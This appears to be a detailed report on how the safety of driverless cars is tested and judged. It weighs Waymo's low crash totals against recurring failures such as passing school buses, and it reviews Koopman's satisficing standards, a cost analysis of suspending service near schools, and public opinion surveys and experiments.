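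A careful driver might not have gone any slower. The girl crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard, and the car was already 8 mph below the limit. But a parent who knew the school might well expect a child to run out from between the waiting cars. Measuring how fast careful drivers pass similar queues on school mornings would help settle the question in a way that a model of reaction times cannot.

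*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) argues that a reference driver should notice risks early enough to avoid reacting sharply. In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) make the broader criticism that simulated tests mostly examine whether a vehicle avoids collisions and neglect the rest of its driving. Britain's draft principles would cover the approach to the school, because they call for vehicles to predict hazards as well as respond to them.

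Michigan's competency test can also miss that a car approaches too fast. In the Tesla trial, the team measured the car's usual speed on the test road, 20 mph, and designed the cases around it. A car that habitually drove too fast would have faced cases that were passable at its higher speed. The driving intelligence test is better at detecting this fault, because a car that keeps putting itself in dangerous positions will crash more often over a whole lap.

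### Combining the tests before release

Each test leaves something out, so a company can combine several in a safety case. Waymo's collision tests, for instance, exclude sensor failures, which the company examines through hazard analysis and checks of the vehicle's hardware and software. It also looks for unexpected problems by simulating how its software would have driven in situations its cars recorded on public roads, and it uses track tests to check the simulator.

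Suppose a company wants to show that its cars pose no unreasonable risk to children near schools. In its safety case, it might claim that the cars detect children who are partly hidden, slow down where children are likely to appear, and brake promptly when one runs out. Track tests could support the first claim, recordings of drives past schools the second, and comparison with a reference driver the third. An assessor could see that good braking results don't show that the cars approach schools slowly enough. But if the company didn't think to include a claim about approach speed, the assessor might not notice the omission.

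The new UN rules rely heavily on safety cases. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that an early draft emphasised safety cases over a single performance figure. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative said at a UN meeting in March that the rules depended more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring after release than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Manufacturers will also have to show that their simulators are credible, UN News reports.

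This flexibility lets regulators assess very different vehicles, but it gives more weight to judgement and to the company's own arguments. A fixed test makes vehicles easier to compare. However, developers who know its situations in advance can train their software to pass without improving its driving elsewhere, as a learner might practise only on the streets around the test centre. Michigan's simulated traffic makes this harder because it changes on every lap.

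Simulated traffic can mislead in other ways. The Michigan simulator's crash rate for human drivers almost matches the real one, partly because the team tuned the simulated drivers' mistakes to fit real crash data. So the match is weak evidence that real drivers would respond to a hesitant robotaxi as the simulated ones do. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it is still difficult to simulate realistic human behaviour over long periods, or what a vehicle's sensors would detect.

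A safety case also needs checking after release. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how Waymo monitors whether its cars perform as well on the road as approval required. But monitoring finds some faults only after the public has encountered them, as happened with the school buses.

People outside the companies can rarely check the evidence. Liu and colleagues found that developers had disclosed few details of their internal tests. Waymo has published its collision-testing method, but not the pass marks for its twelve release criteria. The Michigan team could test a Tesla by attaching a GPS unit to a car that anyone can buy. Waymo does not sell its robotaxis, so an outside team would need the company's cooperation or a regulator's help to run the same test on one.

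## The argument over averages and recurring failures

People who agree on every fact about a driverless fleet can still disagree about whether it belongs on the road. Some think Waymo's low injury rate should decide the matter, because it measures the harm the cars do. Others think no crash rate can excuse cars that keep driving past stopped school buses. Much of this disagreement is about values, but part of it depends on numbers nobody has published.

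### The case for totals

The case for judging a self-driving fleet by its crash totals starts with the harm that human drivers do. Doximity's *An Open Letter from the Medical Community on America’s Road Deaths*, which the doctors Jonathan Slotkin and Eric Topol organised in May 2026, reports that more than 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024 and that crashes are the leading cause of death for Americans aged 16 to 24. The clinicians who signed it argue that a medical treatment with benefits as large as Waymo's would change the standard of care.

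On this view, a death counts the same whether a drunk driver or a software fault causes it. If driverless cars replace drivers who would have killed more people, every year of delay leads to more deaths. A robotaxi's faults matter only to the extent that they hurt people, and the crash totals already include the people they have hurt.

*AI vs. Human Drivers*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier, quotes an essay in which Slotkin compares self-driving cars to a drug trial. Researchers sometimes end a trial early because the treatment works so well that it would be unethical to keep giving other patients a placebo. Schneier contrasts this with the view of a co-author of the book *Driving Intelligence*, who thinks regulators would have halted a drug trial after as many deaths as automated vehicles have been involved in.

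The argument for halting the trial is weak, because a trial should be judged by whether treated patients die more often than untreated ones. But medicine doesn't rely only on averages. Regulators can approve a drug for most patients and warn doctors not to give it to the few it harms. Patients in a trial have also agreed to take part, unlike a child crossing in front of a robotaxi.

Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) points out that Waymo employees wrote the main study behind the letter. Slotkin says neither organiser is paid for this advocacy or has a financial interest in a driverless-car company. The clinicians want every operator to report its mileage, and they want independent auditors to check the results against police, insurance and medical records.

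In Northeastern Global News' *How safe are self-driving cars really?*, Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, accepts that Waymo's cars seem no deadlier than human drivers. But he thinks calling them safer takes the statistics "one step too far", partly because the cars had driven so little on freeways. His caution is still justified for deaths and freeway driving, but no longer for injuries on surface streets.

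### What delay might cost

In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled how many lives would be saved by allowing automated cars onto the market when they were 10% safer than the average human driver, compared with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes the 500 scenarios they examined, which differed in how quickly people bought the cars and how quickly the cars improved, among other things. Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in every scenario, and in the short term in most.

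In one example, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. They become about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of US driving by 2060, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. If nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040 instead, people adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

The early cars' weaknesses cause few deaths in this example because few of the cars are in use at first, and they have improved by the time they are common. The benefit therefore depends on steady improvement, which RAND expects to come partly from driving more miles.

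The model is less useful for deciding what to do about a known fault, because it adds up deaths without distinguishing the situations in which they happen. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would already pass a 75% test if injuries were the measure, and most of the company's critics are not asking it to wait for an even lower crash rate. Keeping cars off certain streets for a few months is also very different from a 20-year delay.

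Kalra also warned that a backlash after a crash could "grind the industry to a halt", and thought the cars should probably be introduced when they were somewhere between barely better than average and nearly perfect. Kalra's spouse was then president of Nuro, a self-driving car company, though RAND says this did not influence the work. Gustav Markkula, a transport researcher at the University of Leeds, told Professional Engineering that people might reject cars that caused crashes in new ways, even if they crashed less often. So even someone who cares only about total deaths has a practical reason to worry about conspicuous faults.

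Waymo cites the RAND work to explain why it doesn't wait for perfection. It also responds to the concern that robotaxis will increase traffic, incorrectly claiming that they could cause a net rise in crashes only if total driving grew by more than 80%. If robotaxis have 82% fewer injury crashes, replacing a human-driven mile removes 82% of that mile's risk, and each additional robotaxi mile adds 18% as much risk as a human-driven mile. Robotaxis could therefore add about 4.6 new miles for every mile they replaced before crashes increased.

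Waymo therefore understates its safety case for trips that passengers would otherwise have made by car. But a trip that a passenger would otherwise have made by train replaces no human driving, so it adds to the risk on the roads.

### Koopman's case

Koopman agrees that a fleet should cause no more harm overall than human drivers, but argues that this is only a minimum. The argument can be set out in six steps:

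1. A fleet must do no more harm overall than comparable human drivers.
2. Total harm can fall while the remaining harm gathers in one kind of situation or falls on one group of people.
3. People can reasonably reject that outcome, especially if the victims are vulnerable or the cars could have avoided hurting them.
4. A low total is therefore necessary but not sufficient.
5. Giving some victims more weight in the total doesn't solve the problem, because a large enough gain for one group can still outweigh another group's loss.
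6. A fleet should therefore meet a separate minimum standard for each important aspect of safety.

Koopman calls such concentrations risk hot spots. They include incidents that involve the same traffic violation, the same vulnerable group of victims or the same design fault. They also include failures to slow down in places like playgrounds, and cases in which a car reduces its own risk by increasing other people's, for instance by stopping in a lane and blocking an ambulance.

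A thought experiment supports the second and third steps. Suppose every car in the United States starts driving itself tomorrow and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a marked school-zone crosswalk, killed by a speeding car that has just run a red light. Koopman expects the public would care more about the 10,000 children than the 30,000 lives saved, and thinks they would be right to. Far more child pedestrians would die than do now, since human drivers killed 7,522 pedestrians of all ages in 2022.

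The example is persuasive partly because the deaths have a single, obvious cause. Someone who cared only about the total would also want to fix the cars or keep them out of school zones, since either could save another 10,000 lives. The two views conflict only if nobody can fix or avoid the fault. The choice is then between 10,000 dead children and 40,000 dead people, some of them children. Many people who were horrified by the original example might reluctantly choose the 10,000.

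Koopman doesn't claim that human drivers would be better in that case, but does suggest that public acceptance may begin with cars that save somewhat fewer lives but meet the other requirements. Anyone who judges by totals will object that more people would then die so that deaths could be distributed more fairly. This is the central disagreement between the two sides, and more crash data cannot settle it.

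Another of Koopman's hypothetical examples has no single fault to fix. In it, robotaxi passengers never die, but pedestrian deaths triple to about 22,600 a year. Total deaths fall by more than two-fifths, while people who may be too poor to use robotaxis face three times the risk when they walk. The example is a reason to check results for each group of road users, but it doesn't describe Waymo's present fleet, which has had 93% fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

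After the school-bus violations in Austin, Koopman proposed that in every situation, a robotaxi should be no more dangerous than a careful and competent human driver. Britain's draft principles also use a careful and competent driver as their benchmark, but Koopman says explicitly that good driving elsewhere cannot make up for a failure. Under his standard, a company whose cars are too dangerous around stopped school buses should exclude those buses from its operational design domain until the cars improve enough to meet it.

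### Several standards instead of one score

Koopman borrows a method called satisficing from the social scientist Herbert Simon. Instead of looking for the design with the best overall score, an engineer sets a minimum for each requirement and accepts a design that meets them all. People shut in a room need both air and water, for example, and extra air does not make up for having no water. Koopman lists eight constraints for automated vehicles:

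| Constraint | Minimum standard |
|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | No more harm overall than comparable human driving |
| Defensive driving | Avoids crashes as well as a competent commercial driver |
| No risk transfer | No substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group of road users |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | No uncorrected defect of the kind that leads to a recall |
| Road rules | Obeys them unless a reasonable driver would have good cause not to |
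| Non-negligence | Does nothing that could cost a human driver their licence |
| Industry standards | Conforms to the relevant safety and security standards |
| Transport system | Does not raise overall risk by adding traffic or drawing people away from safer transport |

These standards also protect developers from demands for perfection. Koopman thinks that once a fleet meets the minimum standard for crash rates, nobody should hold it back until the rate falls further.

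Some of the standards are hard to apply to a fleet. A person who illegally passed 24 school buses would probably lose their licence, but Austin's 24 violations came from about 200 cars running the same software. The record looks appalling if the software counts as one driver, but much less so if each car does. Koopman acknowledges that deciding how to count such violations is complex.

Setting minimum standards also involves a less visible trade-off. Suppose the limit on risk transfer is a 5% increase in pedestrian deaths. A fleet that saves 30,000 lives but raises pedestrian deaths by 6% fails, while one that saves 100 lives and raises them by 4% passes. A regulator could avoid this result by responding to small breaches with a limited restriction instead of a ban, but it would then be weighing benefits against harms again.

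Human drivers also fail several of these standards. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Koopman and the law professor William Widen, accepts that the same idea of safety should apply to people. But a regulator can keep a new fleet off the road far more easily than remove millions of existing drivers. If it rejects a fleet for failing one standard, the people who drive instead may fail more of them.

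The two approaches can overlap. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that a comparison with human drivers should cover injuries as well as deaths and consider whether vulnerable road users face more risk. Waymo already publishes separate results for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Anyone who requires an improvement for each of those groups accepts part of Koopman's argument, even if they still call their test a comparison of totals.

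### Four reasons to pay attention to patterns

Critics often combine four reasons for taking recurring failures seriously. One way to separate them is to ask which would still matter if it were certain that a fleet's total harm would always stay low.

One reason recurring failures matter is that they can predict future harm. A fault that has hurt nobody so far may injure someone as the fleet grows, long before it is visible in the crash total. This reason would no longer apply if harm were certain to be low.

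A pattern of failures can also show whether a company can find and fix its faults. In NHPR's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'* (2025), Slotkin argues that people pass school buses out of impatience, whereas a software update can quickly correct a robot. If updates reliably did this, most faults would be short-lived.

In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* (June 2026), Koopman argues that Waymo's record contradicts this. Waymo applied quick fixes for floods, school buses and construction zones, kept operating, and then had more incidents of each kind. The freeway entries in autumn 2026 strengthened the argument.

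There is evidence on the other side too. School-bus violations in Austin became less frequent after the update, and Waymo's rate of airbag crashes roughly halved in its more recent driving. The company seems good at improving its cars' everyday driving but slower to correct rare faults, perhaps because it takes longer to tell whether those fixes have worked. The delay would matter much less if total harm were certain to stay low, since the main reason to fix faults is to prevent harm.

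A low total risk would not make it fair to put the remaining danger on people who get none of the benefit. Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi and get something in return, but road workers and children at a bus stop don't choose to be near one. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) includes this kind of risk transfer among the problems that a comparison of net risk can miss.

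To show that risk has shifted, however, critics need evidence that a group is worse off than it would be with human drivers. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department happened around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district. But the Tenderloin has some of the city's heaviest demand for emergency services, so robotaxis there would meet more fire engines even if they drove no worse than elsewhere. The 11 incidents alone don't show that the district's residents bear an unfair share of the risk.

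The last reason is that some failures break rules other people rely on. If children could no longer count on traffic stopping for a school bus, parents might have to walk them across the road, and road crews might need lookouts to watch for robotaxis in closed lanes. Such precautions could keep the crash total low, but the total would not reflect the added time and worry, so this reason would apply even if nobody ever got hurt.

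The argument that people rely on cars to obey traffic rules is stronger for some rules than others. Koopman and Widen imagine a study showing that cars have fewer rear-end crashes if they roll slowly through stop signs at clear intersections. They think people would still see automated law-breaking as an unreasonable risk. But nobody is relying on the car to stop at an empty intersection, so the case for strict obedience there needs another reason, such as the chance that the car has failed to detect a pedestrian.

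### Human faults, narrow categories and the cost of stopping

Defenders of robotaxis reply that human driving also has serious recurring failures, such as drunk driving. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* adds that nearly all drivers think they are better than average, so they judge machines against an idealised version of themselves. Americans accept some preventable harm from bad drivers. For example, the law does not require new cars to have devices that stop drunk people from driving, although these would prevent some deaths.

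Koopman answers that companies already treat drunk driving as a special problem when they advertise that computers never drink. The police don't excuse a drunk driver because most drivers are sober, or because that driver is careful on other days. But they don't ban everyone from driving either. Treating robotaxis the same way would mean letting them drive where they do well while acting against specific behaviour, such as passing school buses, which even an imperfect driver can avoid.

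A harder objection is that critics can define situations so narrowly that any system will fail in some of them. If driving were divided into 1,000 situations and a fleet had a 99% chance of matching a careful human in each, it would still be expected to fall short in about ten. If Koopman's standard were applied literally to every possible situation, it would rule out almost any fleet. Koopman and Widen warn that the road may present a very large number of hazards, each extremely rare.

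Koopman partly answers this by limiting the strictest demand to clear-cut situations that a reasonable driver could easily control. It would also help to limit it to failures that have recurred in foreseeable situations. School buses meet all these conditions, since state laws specify what drivers must do and Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do it. A pickup being towed at an odd angle is different, because few people would have thought to test for it. Hitting one would not show that a fleet was unfit to drive, but the company would then know about the problem and should be expected to correct it.

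The most serious objection to suspending a service is that it can put people back into more dangerous cars. Critics answer that a company can instead restrict its cars only where the fault occurs. Waymo did this in May 2026, when it stopped using freeways but kept driving on other roads, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Waymo pauses US freeway robo-taxis to update software*.

Such restrictions work only if the cars can tell where they apply. Waymo's narrower restriction in April, meant to keep its cars out of mapped construction zones, did not prevent the entries in May. Koopman concludes that such limits are hard to make work because companies cannot track every hazard in real time. Koopman's own suggestion that Waymo avoid school buses while they are loading has the same problem. Published timetables make bus stops easier to avoid than unexpected roadworks, but buses run late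 and routes change.

### Whether to suspend service near schools

The harm a suspension does depends heavily on how much driving it stops. Suppose a fleet has 0.52 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers have 3.25, the rates Waymo reports for Austin. Suppose also that the fleet's cars would illegally pass 60 stopped school buses over a school year. When the fleet stops driving certain miles, human drivers drive 80% of them instead, and nobody drives the rest. If human drivers illegally pass a third as many buses per mile, the replacement drivers would make 60 × ⅓ × 0.8 = 16 illegal passes, so a suspension would prevent a net 44.

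Suspending service near schools and bus stops at bus times removes 200,000 robotaxi miles. The number of extra injury crashes is:

miles removed × (share replaced × human rate − robotaxi rate) = 0.2 × (0.8 × 3.25 − 0.52) = 0.416

The suspension reduces injuries overall only if the 44 passes it prevents would together have injured more than 0.416 children on average, or about one child per 106 passes.

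The table compares this with two alternatives. In one, the fleet stops all service in the city at bus times, which removes 2 million miles. In the other, the cars keep running but detour around the bus stops, which adds 10,000 miles and prevents all 60 passes, because no human drivers take over.

| Option | Extra injury crashes per year | Illegal passes prevented | Passes per child injury at which the option breaks even |
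|---|---|---|---|
| Stop all service at bus times | 4.16 | 44 | 11 |
| Stop service near schools at bus times | 0.416 | 44 | 106 |
| Detour around bus stops | 0.005 | 60 | 11,500 |

The true risk per pass is probably much lower than one in 106. National figures suggest about one death for every 16 million illegal passes. Even if 1,000 children were injured for each one killed, that would be one injury in about 16,000 passes. At that risk, suspending service near schools would cause about 150 times as many injury crashes as it prevented. The detours would cause about 1.5 injury crashes for each one they prevented, so they would be worthwhile if hitting a child counted as at least 1.5 ordinary injury crashes, many of which are minor.

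The risk per pass is the most important unknown, and the national average could be a poor guide to it. A robotaxi may brake faster than a human driver if a child appears, but it may also pass where most people would stop. Records of how close children were to the cars in each violation would help narrow the range of estimates.

How passengers would travel without the service matters almost as much. If human drivers replaced less than 16% of the suspended miles, stopping the service would reduce injuries even if the passes were harmless, because there would be so much less driving. The company could prevent most of the passes by putting trained drivers in its cars near schools, and the cost would be mainly financial.

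The number of passes also matters. If a software update cut the fleet's illegal passes from 60 to 16, a suspension would no longer prevent any, because the replacement drivers would make just as many. The human benchmark matters less. With the lower Austin rate from the IIHS method, 2.09 per million miles, the break-even point for the suspension near schools falls from one injury in 106 passes to one in 191, which is still far above the likely risk.

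These calculations include only injuries, so they leave out the value of being able to rely on traffic to stop for a school bus. Using detours to protect that reliability would add about one injury crash every 190 years, an increase that even someone who gives the rule little weight could accept. Stopping all service at bus times would add about four injury crashes a year, and a city would have to decide whether upholding the rule was worth that many.

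## What would persuade the public

Koopman expects the public to care more about a fleet's recurring failures than about its low crash total. Surveys and experiments could test this prediction, but those published so far suggest that most people don't think driverless cars have a low crash total in the first place.

### Where opinion stands

Most Americans do not want to ride in a driverless car. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports that 71% of 5,119 US adults surveyed from 17 to 23 February 2026 would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in one. A further 16% would be somewhat comfortable, and only 7% would be extremely or very comfortable. Batur and Pendyala's *America Meets the Self-Driving Car* reports a similar result from a university survey of 8,567 adults in February and March 2026, in which about a quarter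 said they would feel comfortable riding alone in a driverless car.

Many people also think the cars are dangerous. In May 2026, the polling company YouGov asked 1,112 US citizens whether it was currently safer to ride in a driverless car or in a car driven by an average person (*Driverless Cars*, 2026). In response, 65% chose the car driven by an average person, 7% chose the driverless car, and the rest saw no difference or weren't sure. Just over half opposed driverless taxis in their own city or town, while 31% supported them.

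The question covered all driverless cars, so some respondents may have been thinking of Tesla or Cruise. But Waymo provides more than 95% of US robotaxi rides, and its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have. If the 65% were thinking of Waymo's driving on surface streets, they were very probably wrong.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a charity funded mainly by motor clubs, has asked about 2,000 drivers the same questions each year since 2019. *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that drivers became less comfortable with fully automated taxis, private cars and buses over that period. Their trust in Level 4 and Level 5 cars to avoid a crash also fell, while their trust in Level 2 driver assistance rose. In 2025, 81% were very or extremely concerned that a Level 5 car might malfunction, compared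 with 47% for Level 2. The question about taxis described a Level 5 vehicle, which can drive anywhere and is therefore more capable than today's robotaxis.

The foundation also compared the answers of 316 drivers who took part both early and late in the period. Of those who first preferred a Level 4 or Level 5 car, 57% later chose a lower level. Some of that change is probably noise, because anyone who starts at the top can only move down, and nearly half of those who first wanted no automation moved up.

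The foundation suggests that news of robotaxis driving badly, such as passing stopped school buses, may have shaped opinion. But the school-bus violations cannot explain the decline, because they became widely known only after the foundation's last survey, around July or August 2025. Gallup found a smaller drop over a similar period. The Miami Herald reports that the share of Americans who consider driverless vehicles the safest option fell from 18% in 2018 to 13% in October 2025.

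Local polls are more mixed. Two of those in the table come from campaign groups. GrowSF, which urges San Francisco's government to embrace the technology, published its results in *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025). The Texas poll by Safe Autonomous Vehicles Everywhere in the United States (SAVE-US) appears in FOX 4's *Poll* (2026) without a sample size. The San Francisco Chronicle's poll appears in Mass Transit, the Denver poll appears in Axios' *Poll*, and the Los Angeles figures come from the University of Southern California's LABarometer survey (2026).

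| Place | Sponsor | Date | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | GrowSF, a campaign group | July 2025 | 802 voters | 67% support driverless passenger service, 29% oppose it |
| San Francisco | San Francisco Chronicle | 2026 | 1,077 registered voters | 42% call self-driving cars a good thing, 18% are negative, 39% have mixed feelings |
| Los Angeles County | University of Southern California | February to May 2026 | 1,280 residents | 9% consider driverless cars safe from accidents |
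| Austin, Dallas, Houston | SAVE-US, a campaign group | June 2026 | Not given | 36%, 25% and 22% consider them safe |
| Denver | Colorado Polling Institute | August 2026 | 400 likely voters | 58% are unlikely to ride, 32% are likely to, 10% already have |

The questions differ too much to rank the cities. Someone in San Francisco could support the service and still doubt that it is safe. The Los Angeles figure is less damning when compared with the other answers. Only 12% considered Uber and Lyft safe from accidents, and only 27% said so of private cars. Many people there seem to think all road travel is dangerous.

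Public opinion also depends on concerns that crash data cannot address, such as job losses. In YouGov's May survey, 59% named job losses as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, and the same share named technical malfunctions. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that an analysis of 4,631 people's answers to a Pew survey found low confidence in both the cars' safety and their effect on driving jobs. People who oppose robotaxis to protect taxi drivers' jobs have no reason to change their minds when the injury rate falls.

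### How safe people say the cars must be

Before driverless taxis were common, psychologists tried to find out how safe people would want them to be. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019), Peng Liu of Tianjin University in China and two colleagues gave 499 people scenarios with different levels of crash risk and measured what share accepted each level.

Such data let researchers compare the risks that people accept from machines with those they accept from human drivers. Suppose half of people accept human driving when it causes 4 deaths per 100 million miles, but half accept self-driving cars only when they cause 1. Self-driving cars would then have to be four times as safe for as many people to accept them. Liu, Wang and Vincent reported four studies in China and South Korea in which people required self-driving vehicles to be four to five times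 as safe as human-driven ones.

Being four to five times as safe means having 75% to 80% fewer crashes. Waymo's injury-crash rate is already about 5.6 times lower than its human benchmark, which meets that standard. Its cars have not driven far enough to show the same for deaths.

Researchers have offered several reasons why people want self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers, not just equally safe. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, pointed out that most drivers believe they are better than average. To them, a car that is slightly safer than the average driver seems less safe than driving themselves. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, added algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on automated decisions. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) reviews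 this work and also mentions the greater moral outrage people feel when a machine causes harm.

People's high opinion of their own driving explains little of their doubt about self-driving cars, at least in the United States. In a YouGov poll, 65% thought a car driven by an average person was safer than a driverless one, and the share rose only to 72% when the question was about a car "driven by you". Most people would apparently still trust an average driver more than a driverless car even if they judged their own skill accurately.

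A UK survey shows how people's willingness to use automated vehicles changes with the level of safety. In December 2024, DG Cities asked 1,000 people whether they would use a vehicle that was more or less safe than a competent and careful human driver, the standard that Britain has chosen. Suraci reports the survey in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*. DG Cities hopes its research will help build that support.

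| Safety compared with a competent and careful driver | Willing to use it |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| Equally safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

A vehicle that only just met the British standard would attract a little over a third of people. Reaching equal safety still made the biggest difference, adding 33 percentage points to the share willing to use the vehicle, while each later step added about 20. A quarter of people were unwilling to use it even when it was much safer.

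In a second DG Cities survey, in February 2025, the share of people who would support the widespread introduction of automated vehicles almost doubled if the vehicles would reduce deaths and serious injuries by 10% rather than leave them unchanged. That improvement is much smaller than the four- or fivefold one in the earlier studies. But the questions were different, and a person might welcome a 10% gain without thinking it was enough.

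Both British surveys asked people to take the safety level as given, but in real life people have to decide whether to believe it. Nobody has a crash rate for competent and careful drivers, so it isn't clear which row of the table would apply to Waymo. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that 73% of Britons were uneasy about driverless cars, the highest share of any country in the study.

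People may also undervalue safer cars because they underestimate how dangerous roads are. In 2023, 29,711 people were killed or seriously injured on UK roads. When DG Cities asked respondents to guess the number, 92% were too low, and the average guess was 11,402. A 10% reduction would spare about 3,000 people a year, but someone who believed the average guess would expect it to spare about 1,100. Suraci recommends public education, but the survey did not test whether learning the true number makes people more favourable towards self-driving cars.

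### Randomised experiments

Researchers can test whether a piece of evidence changes minds by choosing at random who sees it. The groups then differ only by chance and by what they saw, so researchers can attribute a large difference in their opinions to the evidence.

Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues (2025), in *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception*, came closest to comparing safety figures with a failure. They randomly assigned 70 people to three groups. One group learned that self-driving vehicles had 9.1 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.1 for human drivers. Another learned that human error accounts for 94% of serious crashes and that self-driving vehicles could save lives. The third received no information about risk.

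The information had a strong effect at first, and differences between the groups accounted for about 43% of the variation in trust. Everyone then watched videos of two real driverless rides, in random order. One ride went smoothly. In the other, the car could not get through a construction zone, a remote support team gave it incorrect guidance, and the passenger got no clear explanation. After each video, people rated their trust in the car from 1 to 7.

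| Information before the videos | Trust after the smooth ride | Trust after the failed ride |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars crash more | 5.12 | 3.22 |
| Self-driving cars could save lives | 5.35 | 3.49 |
| None | 5.18 | 3.39 |

Trust was almost two points lower after the failed ride in all three groups. The earlier information made a difference of less than 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. The failed ride also left people more anxious and more hostile towards the car.

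The experiment doesn't show that one failure outweighs every statistic. The reassuring message described what the technology might do and gave no crash rate for any actual fleet. The alarming message did give one, but it had self-driving cars crashing more often than human drivers, the opposite of Waymo's record in the IIHS study. People also rated each ride right after watching it, so what happened on the ride was bound to be the main influence on their ratings. A person might give a failed ride a low score and still think the cars should be allowed on the road.

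When the researchers tested whether the information affected trust in the rides, they adjusted for how much people trusted self-driving cars just after receiving it, which removes part of the effect they were looking for. A simpler analysis of how risky the rides seemed made no such adjustment and also found no effect, which makes the lack of an effect on trust more believable. But with only about 23 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect. The participants were recruited through university email and had an average age of 25.

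In another randomised experiment, about 940 Americans read descriptions of either self-driving technology or its manufacturer. Each description presented its subject as high or low in competence and high or low in integrity, meaning honesty and good intentions. Presenting either the technology or the manufacturer as high in integrity increased support for policies that favour self-driving cars. Competence made a clear difference in descriptions of the technology but little in descriptions of the manufacturer.

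The effects were small, with integrity explaining about 1% of the variation in support for these policies. The experiment also compared flattering descriptions with unflattering ones, so part of the difference may come from the unflattering ones lowering support. It gives some reason to think that a company's reputation could depend on its honesty about a fault as well as on the fault itself, but the descriptions covered general qualities, and a real company would have to earn that reputation.

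*Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability* (Cho, 2026) is a registered experiment in which 4,200 people receive different information about liability law before judging who should pay for a crash. The forthcoming results may show how people assign blame to driverless cars, but the experiment was not designed to compare crash totals with recurring failures.

### Polls before and after incidents

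The largest known shift in opinion happened in San Francisco. In GrowSF's polls of voters there, support for driverless passenger services rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025, and opposition fell from 51% to 29%. The change is far too large to be sampling error, since the 2025 poll had a margin of 3.5 points. When GrowSF asked the 539 supporters to explain their view in their own words, the most common reason, given by 30%, was that the cars drive more safely than humans. Another 16% said the cars were safer than ride-hailing services.

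These answers suggest that safety matters to supporters, but they don't show how supporters came to believe the cars were safe. Supporters might have read Waymo's figures, taken a ride, or watched the cars stop for pedestrians every day for two years. Some may have liked the service first and settled on safety as the reason afterwards. GrowSF did not ask the question of people who were still opposed, so its results cannot show what failed to persuade them.

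The companies on the road changed as well. In September 2023, voters were judging both Cruise and Waymo, and a Cruise car had collided with a fire engine the month before. GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) says incidents involving Cruise had added to public scepticism. Cruise was gone by July 2025, and losing the operator with the worse reputation could explain part of the rise in support, even if nobody had changed their mind about Waymo.

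The polls cannot show how people reacted when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian on 2 October 2023, because the crash happened a few weeks after the first poll. Support might have fallen to 30% that autumn and recovered before the second. The second poll shows only that the crash did not permanently turn the city against driverless cars.

YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025) found that 25% of 1,164 US citizens were enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars in September 2025. Over the following months, Waymo's school-bus violations became news and it recalled its fleet to address them. Its cars also blocked intersections during the San Francisco power cut, and one hit a child in Santa Monica. YouGov's figure still rose to 32% by May 2026, an increase slightly larger than chance would normally explain.

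Even so, enthusiasm might have risen further without the incidents. One sign of this is in YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026), which reports that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened during 2026 while more of them were considering using it. These results are compatible, because a person can think less of a company and still want a ride when its cars arrive in their city.

A better way to measure the effect of an incident is to compare two cities over the same months. Suppose support falls from 50% to 42% in a city where cars have been passing school buses, and from 50% to 47% in a similar city where they haven't. The national mood would account for about 3 points of the first city's fall and the local violations for about 5. This method requires a poll in both cities before the news breaks, which is one reason to run such polls regularly. The method would be harder to use for the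 freeway ban of November 2026, because Waymo paused its freeway rides everywhere.

### Riding in one and living near them

In Pew's survey, 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. Riding in one may well reassure people, but those who were already comfortable are also more likely to try it.

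Self-selection alone could explain Pew's figures if people who were already very comfortable were about nine times as likely as others to take a ride. Out of 1,000 adults, about 50 have had a ride, and 20 of those are very comfortable. About 48 of the other 950 are very comfortable too. So 20 of the 68 very comfortable people have had a ride (29%), compared with 30 of the 932 others (3%).

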